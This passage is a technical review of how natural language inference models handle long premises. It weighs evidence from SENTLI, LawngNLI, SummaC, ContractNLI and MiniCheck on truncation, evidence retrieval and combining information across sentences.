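The ranges are rough, since the average CNN/DailyMail article in the training set is longer than the upper end of its range. Still, a premise of 60 words is probably a Wikipedia passage or a false summary, and one of 600 words is almost certainly a news article. Test pairs with a false summary as the premise are never entailed, so they lower the share of entailed pairs among short premises, which in turn lowers the F1 a given model can reach on those premises.

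#### Longer hypotheses

Longer premises also tend to come with longer hypotheses, which add a separate difficulty because a summary is entailed only if the article supports every claim in it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a five-sentence summary of a report on Hurricane Andrew. The article fully supports four of the sentences, but the other dates the storm to 1989, and that error alone makes the pair "not entailed".

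Suppose a model recognizes a supported sentence 95% of the time and accepts a summary only if it accepts every sentence. If its errors are independent, it accepts a true one-sentence summary 95% of the time and a true five-sentence summary 77% of the time, however long the article is. Yin and colleagues found that F1 falls as hypotheses get longer. To measure the effect of premise length, researchers therefore have to keep hypothesis length roughly constant.

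### SENTLI: a model trained on short pairs

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*. Their model, SENTLI, is a version of T5, a transformer that produces its answers as text. They trained it on about 1.65 million pairs from SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. ANLI has the longest premises of the five, but only a tenth of them exceed 111 tokens.

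The researchers then tested SENTLI on DocNLI without training it on DocNLI. They removed the pairs taken from ANLI because the model had trained on that dataset. SENTLI scores each of the three usual labels, and they counted a pair as entailed if the entailment score was above 0.5. SENTLI's F1 was 34.5 with this threshold and 40.8 with a stricter one chosen using 500 labelled examples. A T5 model of the same size trained on DocNLI reached 61.8.

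Much of SENTLI's difficulty came from the hypotheses, which are several times as long as those in its training data. Its F1 varied strongly with hypothesis length. Schuster and colleagues suggest that longer hypotheses are more ambiguous because they are likely to contain several claims that could be questioned.

The researchers then kept only the 5,932 pairs with a hypothesis of at most 20 tokens and plotted F1 against premise length. F1 stayed high on premises much longer than those in the training data. It began to drop above about 400 tokens and fell sharply around the model's 512-token input limit, where they had to truncate the premise.

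### What each explanation predicts

Accuracy could fall with passage length for different reasons, and these would produce differently shaped curves. SENTLI's input fits about 485 tokens of the premise alongside the hypothesis and markers.

| Cause | Expected curve |
|---|---|
| Length itself or irrelevant text makes the task harder | a steady decline, starting with the shortest premises |
| The model matches single sentences, and the evidence in longer premises is more scattered | a steady decline |
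| The model trained only on short texts | high up to about 110 tokens, then a fall |
| Truncation | high up to about 485 tokens, then a fall |

The results clearly do not fit a drop in performance at the training length, because SENTLI did well on premises three or four times as long as nearly all of those it had trained on. Its performance did not decline steadily below 400 tokens either, so a few hundred extra tokens did little harm by themselves. The results don't show whether several thousand would.

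A break at the input limit best matches the results, but accuracy starts to drop at about 400 tokens, when the whole premise still fits. This early drop could be an effect of how the researchers grouped the lengths.

The drop also seems too sharp to be explained by truncation. If the evidence for a hypothesis were equally likely to be anywhere in a premise of n tokens, it would be within the 485 tokens that fit in SENTLI's input with a probability of 485/n. That probability declines gradually, from 81% at 600 tokens to 50% at 970.

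For news articles the decline should be gentler still, because reporters put the main facts first. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to mark the most important sentences in 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Nearly 60% of the choices were in the first third of the article and about 25% were in the second. If the evidence for a summary follows the same pattern, a model that reads only the first third of an article sees nearly 60% of it, and a model that reads the first two thirds sees about 85%. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that this pattern is much weaker in XSum, another news collection, than in CNN/DailyMail.

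A change of source may have added to the drop. Most of the pairs with short hypotheses probably come from SQuAD, whose paragraphs rarely exceed 237 words, or about 310 tokens. Premises above 400 tokens are mostly news articles, paired with altered summaries instead of wrong answers to questions. SENTLI might do worse on these pairs even if it could read every word. The share of entailed pairs may also differ between the two sources, which would change F1 even if the model were equally good at both.

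A more direct test is to change the input limit and see whether the break moves with it. No one has published this test for SENTLI, and the results for Longformer disagree. Yin and colleagues found that Longformer generally did better on the development set with more tokens. Qin and colleagues measured an F1 of 45.28 with 512 tokens, 45.96 with 1,024 and 44.42 without truncation.

To get around the limit, Schuster and colleagues instead gave SENTLI the full premise one sentence at a time and used the strongest score for each label. On pairs with a short hypothesis and a premise of more than 512 tokens, this raised F1 to 41, from 21 when the model received the truncated premise as one text. Truncation probably explains part of that difference, but the change also replaced one long input with many short ones like those in the training data. Splitting the truncated premise into sentences as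 well would have separated the two effects.

The improvement also means that many of these short hypotheses depend on a single sentence of the article, since the split version of the system could not combine sentences. The same is probably true of many SQuAD pairs, where one sentence of the paragraph often contains the answer. On such pairs, a model that only matched single sentences would also produce a curve that stays high up to the input limit. SENTLI's curve is therefore evidence about truncation and training length, but it cannot show whether the model combines information from different parts of a passage.

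## Training on short and on long premises: reading-comprehension passages and court opinions

SENTLI performed well on premises much longer than those in its training data, but Mishra and colleagues argue that training on single sentences does not prepare a model for passages. Their long premise conjecture is that this is the main reason NLI models do badly when used to answer reading-comprehension questions or check summaries. Testing the conjecture cleanly requires two models that differ only in the length of their training premises, which is hard to arrange because datasets with long premises usually differ from those with short ones in other ways too.

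### Reading questions turned into hypotheses

Few large NLI datasets had long premises in 2020, but reading-comprehension tests were plentiful. Mishra and colleagues converted four of them into NLI data. As in DocNLI's SQuAD pairs, the passage became the premise, and the question combined with each answer option became a hypothesis. The premise entailed the hypothesis only if the option was correct. For example, a question about which building four captives were inside on Tuesday, combined with the option "CNN headquarters", became "The four captives were inside CNN headquarters on Tuesday."

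A BART model did most of the rewriting. It sometimes left out or invented information, so the researchers kept a sentence only if it was 80 to 120% as long as the question and answer together. Otherwise they applied grammatical rules or joined the question and answer. The conversion lost little information, as RoBERTa scored between 0.3 and 4 percentage points lower on the converted tests than on the original questions and answers.

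The researchers then fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model on each converted test and another on MultiNLI, and evaluated each model on the tests it had not trained on. When a question had a single right answer, the model scored every option and chose the highest-scoring one.

### Accuracy in groups of 50 words

Mishra and colleagues pooled the development sets of all four tests and grouped the examples by premise length in 50-word intervals. The MultiNLI model's accuracy fell sharply on premises longer than 150 words. The model trained on RACE, a collection of exam passages averaging 271 words, was much less affected.

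The table gives the overall scores for each test, with average premise lengths in brackets. The ANLI scores come from the published version of the study, *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Question Answering and Text Summarization* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2021).

| Trained on | CosmosQA (75 words) | DREAM (110) | MultiRC (252) | RACE (271) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
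| Random guessing | 33.33% | 33.33% | 50.00% | 25.00% |
| MultiNLI (22) | 38.11% | 67.76% | 60.58% | 44.34% |
| ANLI (54) | 49.71% | 74.12% | 67.95% | |
| CosmosQA | 83.89% | 72.46% | 48.80% | 49.27% |
| DREAM | 61.00% | 83.99% | 71.08% | 65.01% |
| MultiRC | 43.65% | 67.12% | 81.22% | 58.02% |
| RACE | 73.58% | 83.58% | 77.43% | 83.99% |

These averages alone could produce curves like the published ones. The groups below 150 words must consist mostly of CosmosQA and DREAM examples, and the longer ones mostly of MultiRC and RACE. Even if length made no difference within any of the four tests, the MultiNLI model would score close to 68% where most examples come from DREAM and between 44 and 61% on the longest premises. The RACE model's curve would stay fairly flat, because its four averages all lie between 74 and 84%. RACE's development questions also raise its curve, because they resemble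 the model's training data. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have had to plot each test separately.

### Does premise length explain the scores?

CosmosQA is the hardest case for the conjecture to explain. It has the shortest passages of the four tests, yet the MultiNLI model scored only five points above random guessing on it. The same model scored 68% on DREAM, whose dialogues are about 50% longer than CosmosQA's passages.

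The kind of question is a better explanation. CosmosQA questions require common sense and inferences about what the passage leaves unstated, so the correct option is often likely but not certain. Under MultiNLI's instructions, such a hypothesis is neutral, which counts as "not entailed" here. Learning this convention gives a model little basis for scoring the correct option above the others.

The form of training may matter too. The RACE, DREAM and CosmosQA models were trained to choose the best of several options for the same passage. The MultiNLI and ANLI models were trained to judge one pair at a time, and the MultiRC model seems to have been as well, because a MultiRC question can have several correct answers. On CosmosQA, the two models trained to choose among options on other datasets scored 61% and 74%, while the three trained on single pairs scored between 38% and 50%. If premise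 length explained these scores, the MultiRC model would have scored well above the DREAM model.

MultiRC poses another problem for the conjecture. Most MultiRC questions require combining sentences, so if the MultiNLI model lacked that skill, training on MultiRC should have supplied it. But the MultiRC model scored 67.12% on DREAM, no better than the MultiNLI model. It beat the MultiNLI model by 14 points on RACE, but the DREAM model did better still after training on far shorter passages and only 6,116 questions.

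The amount of training data explains only part of the results. RACE's 87,866 questions have four options each, which gives about 351,000 pairs, slightly fewer than MultiNLI's 393,000. But RACE is much larger than the other three reading tests, which may be why the model trained on it transferred best.

The 2021 paper leaves out the curves but makes a stronger claim, that longer premises are the main reason for the RACE model's advantage. Mishra and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was a difference in vocabulary, which is unlikely to explain much because RACE contains 85 to 97% of the words in the three other tests and MultiNLI contains 84 to 95%.

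The second was the automatic rewriting, which the RACE model had seen in training and the MultiNLI model had not. The researchers chose 200 examples, about half of which the RACE model had gotten right, and rewrote them by hand. With the new wording, its accuracy rose to 55% on MultiRC, 54% on DREAM and 72% on CosmosQA. They conclude that the automatic rewriting had not favored the model. The sample weakens this evidence, because it contained far more of the model's errors than usual, and almost any change of wording would correct some of them by chance. The paper also does not report the MultiNLI model's scores on the handwritten hypotheses, which are needed for the comparison.

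Neither check deals with the topic of the texts, the type of question or the form of training.

### News articles and their summaries

The results on summaries support the conjecture better. In one test, a model receives a news article and five machine-written summaries, at least one of them false, and passes if it scores a correct summary highest. In an easier version, the model compares single sentences from the article with single sentences from the summaries.

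| Trained on | Sentence pairs | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| No NLI data | 56.03% | 50.47% |
| MultiNLI | 81.76% | 49.53% |
| RACE | 86.59% | 75.70% |

The MultiNLI model judged sentence pairs well, but on whole articles it did no better than a RoBERTa model with no NLI training. Topic cannot explain this, since both versions use the same news stories. A RoBERTa model's input holds only about half of a typical article, which must have lowered both models' scores but does not explain the 26-point gap between them. The test has only 530 summaries of about 106 articles, so the gap amounts to roughly 28 articles.

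In the easier version, the model also doesn't have to find the relevant sentence. The MultiNLI model may therefore have failed on whole articles because it could not find the evidence, even if it could have judged that evidence correctly. When the researchers instead scored each article sentence separately, the same model reached 66.36%.

In a second test, models classified single summary sentences as true or false given an article; guessing would give 50% accuracy. Among the four models trained on reading tests, accuracy rose with the length of the training passages: 55.96% for CosmosQA, 75.69% for DREAM, 82.03% for MultiRC and 86.55% for RACE. The ANLI model was an exception, scoring higher than the CosmosQA model, at 62.61%, although ANLI's premises are shorter than CosmosQA's.

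Training on passages clearly helped with articles. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the passages' length, because RACE passages differ from MultiNLI sentences in many other ways.

### LawngNLI: one hypothesis with an excerpt and a full opinion

Bruno and Roth removed many of these differences by pairing the same hypothesis with a short and a long version of the same text. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add a remark in parentheses stating what that case established. Bruno and Roth's dataset, LawngNLI, uses this remark as the hypothesis. The short premise is the pages that the judge cited, and the long premise is the full majority opinion in the earlier case.

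One hypothesis concerns parents who sued the city of Fort Thomas after their son died in a traffic accident. According to it, the city did not act affirmatively to create or increase the risk of harm when it ignored residents' requests for a lower speed limit. The opinion supports this, because the court found that managing traffic on a street was "too attenuated and indirect" to count as an affirmative act. But the opinion also includes the parents' opposing argument, and a model that matched the hypothesis with a sentence from that argument could easily choose the wrong label.

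All the hypotheses started as entailments, since a judge had asserted each one about the cited case. The researchers left a third of them unchanged and converted the rest automatically:

- **Contradiction:** a program added or removed a negation, for instance by changing "did not act" to "acted".
- **Neutral:** a program paired the hypothesis with a similar opinion from another case in the same state (or another federal case), where neither case cited the other.

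They then added a copy of every pair with the negation reversed. The copy of an entailment pair is a contradiction, and the copy of a neutral pair is still neutral, so the presence of "not" alone barely helps predict the label.

The full dataset has about 140,000 pairs. The experiments use only the pairs whose opinions have at most 4,096 tokens, which leaves 71,442 pairs for training and 3,966 for testing. The median opinion in this group has 2,339 tokens, and the median excerpt has 711.

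#### How accurate the labels are

Two crowd workers checked the label of each pair in a sample. Where they chose the same label, it matched the automatic one for 88.8% of the full opinions and 92% of the excerpts. Where both were also certain of their answer, it matched for 94.7% and 97.2%. Bruno and Roth excluded the pairs on which the workers disagreed, about a quarter of the sample, so the labels of the whole dataset may be less accurate. But some of the apparent errors are probably the workers' own. A full opinion contains everything in its excerpt, so its label should be at least as reliable, yet the full opinions had the lower match rate.

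Bruno and Roth also used the 140 checked opinions to test whether labeling errors had affected their comparison of models. On average, the advantage of training on long premises was slightly larger with the workers' labels than with the automatic ones, which is reassuring. But the sample is unusual. The best model scored 87.5% on the whole test set but only 67% on these 140 pairs, even with the automatic labels, and chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference.

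#### The copied paragraphs

Before the experiments, the researchers copied the closing paragraphs of each opinion to its beginning, using as many as it took to reach 512 tokens. They wanted to keep models from relying on cues near the start of an opinion.

After truncation, a model with an input limit of 512 tokens reads only the copied paragraphs, which come from the end of the opinion, and none of the beginning. BART-large, which accepts 1,024 tokens, can read roughly the last 500 and the first 500 tokens of a 3,000-token opinion, about a third of the text.

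### Finding the evidence and learning from long texts

Bruno and Roth suspected that irrelevant text would distract the models, so they repeated the experiments with only five paragraphs of each opinion. They selected these paragraphs with BM25, a keyword search that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the hypothesis, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for paragraph length.

The table shows results for BART-large and for BigBird, a version of RoBERTa that accepts up to 4,096 tokens, enough for nearly all of the text. Neither model had extra NLI training. The margin of error is at most 1.5 points.

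| Trained on | Tested on | BART-large | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|
| excerpts | full opinions | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| excerpts | full opinions, cut to 512 tokens | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| excerpts | five selected paragraphs | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| full opinions | full opinions | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| five selected paragraphs | five selected paragraphs | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| excerpts | excerpts | 89.0% | 84.2% |

BART scored 22 points lower on full opinions than on excerpts when it had trained only on excerpts. Selecting five paragraphs recovered nearly 15 of those points without further training. Training on paragraphs selected the same way added another six, which left BART less than two points below its score on excerpts.

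How much each step adds depends on which comes first. If BART trains on full opinions first, training adds 11.5 points and the keyword search adds nine. Finding the evidence therefore accounts for nine to 15 points, and training for six to 12. The two gains overlap because training on full opinions already teaches the model to ignore some of the irrelevant text.

The search could help BART by restoring paragraphs that truncation had removed. BigBird's input already included those paragraphs, but the search still raised its score by 12 points. That gain must have come from leaving text out, either because the irrelevant paragraphs had interfered with its predictions or because the shorter input was more like the excerpts in its training data. Cutting the opinions to 512 tokens did not lower BigBird's score, so when trained only on excerpts, it evidently gained nothing from the rest of the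 opinion, even though the cited pages are usually there.

#### What the training adds

Bruno and Roth conclude that models need a large dataset of long premises. They compare the best model that was never trained on full opinions (82.5%) with the best model that was (87.5%). The latter, BART, was trained and tested on five paragraphs at a time, so its advantage did not come from training on long inputs.

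More likely, BART learned to handle keyword-search results, in which some paragraphs share words with the hypothesis but do not settle it. Applying the same search to the training excerpts brought no improvement (80.7%), which fits this explanation because an excerpt has few irrelevant paragraphs for the search to pick up.

Adapting to legal texts mattered more than adapting to length. After training on ANLI alone, ALBERT, another BERT-type model, scored 55.1% on excerpts and 50.1% on full opinions, a difference of five points. Training on legal excerpts then raised its score on excerpts by 33 points, to 88.2%. The reading-comprehension results therefore warrant caution, because domain and length changed together in them.

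### Shorter and longer opinions

Bruno and Roth report separate scores for opinions above the median length, from which the scores for the shorter half can be calculated. They also give the scores on excerpts for the same two groups, so readers can check whether the hypotheses about long opinions are harder in themselves. In each row, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of premise.

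| Model and premise | Shorter half of opinions | Longer half | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, excerpts | 90.5% | 87.4% | 3 points |
| BART-large, full opinions | 83.8% | 72.3% | 12 points |
| BigBird, excerpts | 85.9% | 82.4% | 3 points |
| BigBird, full opinions | 77.8% | 74.7% | 3 points |

Both models did about three points worse on the longer half even when they read only the excerpts, so the pairs from long opinions seem slightly harder, perhaps because their excerpts are longer too. BigBird's accuracy fell no further when it read the full opinions, but BART's fell by 12 points. Truncation is the most likely cause of BART's extra fall, because it removes more of a longer opinion.

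The other models, two more versions of BigBird and three of Longformer (which also reads 4,096 tokens), followed the same pattern, losing at most about three points more on full opinions than on excerpts. So in this dataset, most of the decline between shorter and longer opinions comes from truncation and harder questions.

BigBird still scored lower on full opinions than on excerpts, but the gap was about eight points for both the shorter half of the opinions and the longer half.

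### What LawngNLI leaves open

A model can score high on LawngNLI without reading the opinion carefully. The three labels are balanced, so a model that recognized every neutral pair by its subject matter and guessed between the other two labels would score 66.7%. BART got the same score on full opinions after training on excerpts. The closing paragraphs are often enough to identify the subject.

Cues in the hypothesis could make such a model much more accurate. Judges wrote the entailed hypotheses, while a program produced nearly all the contradictions by editing them. Some edited sentences are awkward or implausible as law, which probably explains how BART, after extra training on ANLI, reached 54.4% from the hypothesis alone. Half of the neutral hypotheses are edited too, so these cues cannot identify neutral pairs, and all of that 54.4% therefore comes from telling entailments from contradictions.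 Recognizing every neutral pair would add the remaining third, for a total of about 88%, as high as BART's best result on full opinions.

No model is likely to recognize every neutral pair, because the researchers chose the substitute opinions for their similarity to the hypothesis. But the calculation shows that the keyword search may have helped partly by making it clearer whether the opinion was about the right subject. The comparisons between conditions still show what makes long opinions harder, but not that a model scoring 87.5% has combined several parts of an opinion.

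Editing a negation is also only one way to create a contradiction. A hypothesis can conflict with an opinion because it gives the wrong party or date, or leaves out an exception stated ten paragraphs later. LawngNLI does not test these cases systematically.

The excerpts also differ from the full opinions in more than length. For entailments and contradictions, a judge had picked out those pages because they supported the original remark, so giving the model the excerpt comes close to giving it the evidence. Bruno and Roth acknowledge that this selection may create other differences, but defend it on the grounds that short and long texts differ in similar ways in other fields.

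They limit their claim to have shown the need for long training premises to law. Their experiments also leave out the longest opinions. A tenth of the opinions in the full dataset have more than 9,238 tokens.

### The same split in current models

Large language models still have trouble finding evidence in long documents, though they can read far more text. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about long documents, people marked the pages that contain the evidence. MUSE Glimmer 30B, a model with downloadable weights, answered 73.9% of the questions correctly when it received only the marked pages and 53.2% when it received every page. This 21-point gap is close to BART's gap between excerpts and full opinions, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

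Even when the nine models in *VELD-QA* were given the marked pages and did not have to search, they scored only between 39.1% and 81.7%, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. One search system included the evidence among its first three pages 85.2% of the time when the evidence was on a single page, but only 70.0% of the time when it spanned two or more. A search step like the one in LawngNLI is therefore less reliable on questions that require combining parts of a document.

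*XL-DocBench* (2026) compared models with input limits ranging from 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 to a million for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All the models that read the documents directly became less accurate as the text grew longer. The researchers conclude that truncation does not fully explain the drop, and that the models also have to filter out irrelevant pages.

The need for long training examples may have weakened, however. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on short examples preserved a model's performance on long inputs. In its own experiments, fine-tuning on long examples generally improved performance on short tasks. The model in these experiments, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had already undergone further pre-training on long texts, which extended its input limit to 512,000 tokens. BART and RoBERTa had no such pre-training,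 so they could learn from long documents only during fine-tuning.

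## Judging a document one sentence at a time: SummaC and ContractNLI

In Bruno and Roth's experiments, BART received its five selected paragraphs together. Other systems, like the split version of SENTLI, give the model only one sentence of the document at a time. These systems can handle documents of any length, but they cannot combine information from different sentences.

### Scoring every pair of sentences

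*SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used NLI models to check whether a machine-written summary agrees with its news article. Earlier attempts had failed, including one in which an off-the-shelf NLI model scored 52% where guessing gives 50%. Laban and colleagues thought this was because the models had trained on sentences and then received whole articles. In their example, a model that reads a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary at once gives a probability of 0.91 that the article entails the summary, although nothing in the article supports the last summary sentence.

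Their simpler method has four steps:

1. Split the article and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the article sentence as the premise and the summary sentence as the hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest probability.
4. Average these values over the summary.

If E_ij is the probability that article sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the score is (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij. For the example above, the probabilities are:

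| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The average of the bottom row is 0.67, but it would be 0.985 without the unsupported third sentence. A threshold, chosen separately for each dataset, turns the score into a verdict.

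The maximum depends on a single probability, which may be wrong, so Laban and colleagues also built a version that uses the whole column. It sorts the probabilities into bins and counts them. With five bins, the first column becomes the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two values lie below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. The actual system has 50 bins. It multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds the results to score the summary sentence, and averages the sentence scores over the summary as before. The researchers trained only this small layer, on 10,000 artificial examples, and left the NLI model unchanged. The counts contain no information about what the article sentences mean, so this version cannot combine their content either.

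The researchers tested both versions on six collections of news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on consistent summaries and accuracy on inconsistent ones. The learned version reached 74.4% and the simple one 72.1%. The best earlier method, QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about the article and the summary, scored 69.4%. An NLI model given each whole article and summary scored 61.3%.

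#### Sentences, paragraphs and whole articles

Laban and colleagues then varied how much of the article the model read at once. The table shows balanced accuracy when they split the summary into sentences. The "simple" method takes the highest probability, and the "learned" method uses the counts.

| Unit of the article | MNLI, simple | MNLI, learned | MNLI and VitaminC, simple | MNLI and VitaminC, learned |
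|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | | 73.1% | |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

Splitting the article into sentences added 13 points under the simple rule for a model trained on MultiNLI (MNLI) alone. When the model was also trained on VitaminC, it scored one point higher on whole articles than on single sentences. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that NLI models need sentence-level input to work best.

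It also counts against the long premise conjecture, because VitaminC's premises are short too, averaging 43 tokens compared with 28 in MultiNLI. Unlike MultiNLI, VitaminC pairs the same claim with similar Wikipedia sentences, some of which support it while others refute it. A model trained on such pairs has to attend to small differences in the evidence, which the MultiNLI model may not have learned to do.

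### ContractNLI: whole contracts with marked evidence

News articles are fairly short, and SummaC's datasets do not mark which sentences decide the label. For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and labeled each against the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." The contracts are longer than the news articles, with an average of 78 spans (sentences or list items), and 86% of them exceed BERT's input limit. For every entailment and contradiction, annotators marked the spans that serve as evidence, usually one or two and at most nine.

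The fixed hypotheses give an advantage to models trained on the dataset. When Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol, the accuracy of their BERT-large system fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. A trained model can evidently learn what to look for without the hypothesis text.

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, includes tasks made from ContractNLI, but the model receives only an excerpt of the contract. Scores on these tasks therefore don't measure how well a model handles long documents.

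#### Retrieve-and-predict, and reranking

Schuster and colleagues applied SENTLI, which had not been trained on contracts, to each contract sentence separately. Their retrieve-and-predict rule finds the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score in the contract. If the larger score exceeds 0.5, its label is the answer; otherwise the answer is neutral.

One hypothesis is that confidential information shall only include technical information. The sentence with the highest contradiction score does contradict this, since it defines confidential information as "any information of whatever form" relating to the project. A search by similarity of meaning instead returned clauses on using and disclosing confidential information, which do not show whether the hypothesis is true. But the sentence with the highest entailment score was an irrelevant fragment, "You the subject-matter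 expert".

A second step, reranking, can correct such errors. It joins the K sentences with the highest entailment scores to the K with the highest contradiction scores. It then runs SENTLI again on the combined text, once with each group first, and averages the two results.

The table gives F1 on each label. In the oracle-evidence test, the model receives only the marked spans. Neutral pairs have no evidence to mark, so that test leaves them out.

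| Test and system | Contradiction | Entailment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oracle evidence, no neutral pairs** | | | |
| Most common label for each hypothesis | 23.9 | 64.5 | 44.2 |
| SENTLI | 66.1 | 90.4 | 78.2 |
| SENTLI, also trained on ContractNLI | 81.3 | 97.8 | 89.5 |
| **Full contracts, all three labels** | | | |
| Most common label for each hypothesis | 8.3 | 42.8 | 25.6 |
| SENTLI, retrieve-and-predict | 25.7 | 57.3 | 41.5 |
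| SENTLI, reranking with K = 1 | 36.3 | 65.9 | 51.1 |
| SENTLI, reranking with K = 5 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 52.8 |
| SENTLI, also trained on ContractNLI | 52.1 | 75.4 | 63.7 |
| Koreeda and Manning's system (BERT-large) | 35.7 | 83.4 | 59.5 |

SENTLI's average falls by 37 points between oracle evidence and full contracts, but only part of that drop comes from having to find the evidence. Koreeda and Manning also tested their own system, which reads overlapping windows of the contract, on full contracts without the neutral pairs. With BERT-base, the average F1 was 74 with oracle evidence, 64 on full contracts without neutral pairs, and 53 with them. With BERT-large, the figures were 71, 66 and 60. For both models, about half of the drop came from adding neutral pairs.

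Neutral pairs are especially hard for a rule that takes the highest score, because each additional sentence adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose a model wrongly scores 1% of irrelevant sentences above 0.5, and its errors are independent. It would mislabel 18% of neutral pairs with 20-sentence documents and 55% of those with 80-sentence documents. Its accuracy would fall as documents got longer, even though it judged every sentence equally well and truncated nothing.

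Reranking seems to help mainly by removing false alarms. It raised SENTLI's average by up to 11 points, but by only 0.2 points after training on ContractNLI, which had presumably taught the model to ignore irrelevant clauses. If reranking helped by combining evidence, the trained model should have gained more. On the long DocNLI premises, splitting raised F1 from 21 to 41, and reranking did not improve it further.

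### What a task requires and what a model does

If one sentence of a document is enough to judge the hypothesis, a reader who relies on that sentence alone has read correctly. Relying on one sentence is a shortcut only when the correct inference needs several.

When a sentence-by-sentence system such as SummaC or SENTLI labels a benchmark pair correctly, that is evidence that the pair does not strictly require combining sentences, although the system may have been right by chance. Failures are harder to interpret because the system may have missed a connection between two sentences, misjudged a single sentence, or raised a false alarm.

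Their success is not evidence of how a model that reads the whole document reaches its answer. Suppose one such model uses only the most relevant sentence and another combines everything relevant. If one sentence is always enough and both models find it equally often, they will score the same at every passage length. Telling them apart requires examples on which they would give different answers.

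### When no single sentence decides

Such examples are easy to construct. Take the hypothesis "The vaccine is in a freezer" and four two-sentence documents:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine is in Room 4. | Room 4 is a freezer. | entailment |
| The vaccine is in Room 5. | Room 5 is a freezer. | entailment |
| The vaccine is in Room 4. | Room 5 is a freezer. | neutral |
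| The vaccine is in Room 5. | Room 4 is a freezer. | neutral |

Retrieve-and-predict must get at least one of these wrong, whatever scores the NLI model assigns. To label the last two documents neutral, it needs an entailment score of 0.5 or less for every sentence in them. But the first two documents consist of the same four sentences, so it could not label either an entailment.

The learned version of SummaC fails as well. It adds up one weight per sentence, so the scores of the first two documents have the same sum as those of the last two, and no threshold can separate the two pairs. A better sentence-level model would not help, because a model has to read both sentences together. Reranking allows this, but only for sentences that already scored high on their own. In a long document, these two sentences probably would not score high enough.

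Contracts contain real cases of this kind. In an example from Koreeda and Manning, one clause permits access to confidential information only for the recipient's "Representatives", and another defines Representatives to include professional advisors. A reader needs both clauses to determine whether the recipient may share the information with third parties.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly support inferences over several sentences, but write that they did not observe this limitation in practice because most sentences in their documents are sufficiently self-contained. Laban and colleagues mention a similar problem with summary sentences that merge two article sentences. Splitting the article into blocks of two sentences improved their scores by less than one point. But the blocks do not overlap, so the model's input never contains the second and third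 sentences together, or any two distant sentences.

In ContractNLI, 28% of the pairs have evidence in spans that are not next to each other. The share that requires combining distant spans is probably lower, because annotators marked every relevant span even when one repeated another. Koreeda and Manning expected references to definitions to make pairs harder, but found no such effect. On pairs with the more common label, their system scored 93% with references and 91% without. However, none of the pairs with references had the less common label, so a model could have done well on them without looking up any definition.

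Exceptions did cause errors. A contract may forbid disclosure in one clause and permit it for employees in another, sometimes pages away. Exceptions in a separate span affect 7% of the pairs. The system got none of these pairs right when they had the less common label, compared with 72% on pairs without such exceptions. Given the dataset's size, that zero is based on at most about four pairs. Reranking could help here, because the ban and the exception would score high for opposite labels and the model would then read them together.

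### Checking claims against documents since 2024

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, addressed the problem of scattered evidence in checking the output of large language models. They built training examples much like the freezer documents. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only together, and then a document containing both. A second document omitted one of the sentences and so no longer supported the claim.

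The researchers also combined ten existing datasets into a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, in which people had judged whether documents support claims, most of which were written by language models. The simple version of SummaC scored 67.9% balanced accuracy and the learned version 62.1%. The best MiniCheck model reached 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. These models differ in size and training, so a better measure of the new data is its effect on AlignScore, an earlier fact-checking model. Further training on 14,000 of the synthetic examples raised AlignScore's score from 70.4% to 72.7%.

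That gain may understate what the model learned. Tang and colleagues note that their benchmark does not require reasoning over widely separated evidence. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared benchmarks that differ in this respect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ANLI, with and without 25,200 synthetic examples whose claims draw on several documents. The scores are F1 averaged over the two labels, "supported" and "not supported".

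| Test data | ANLI only | With multi-document examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact datasets | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| HoVer (claims that combine Wikipedia articles) | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| CoverBench (complex claims, some about tables) | 58.5 | 66.0 |

The added training had almost no effect on the LLM-AggreFact datasets but a clear effect on HoVer, where the claims require combining evidence. Tests on LLM-AggreFact alone would have suggested that the model had hardly changed.

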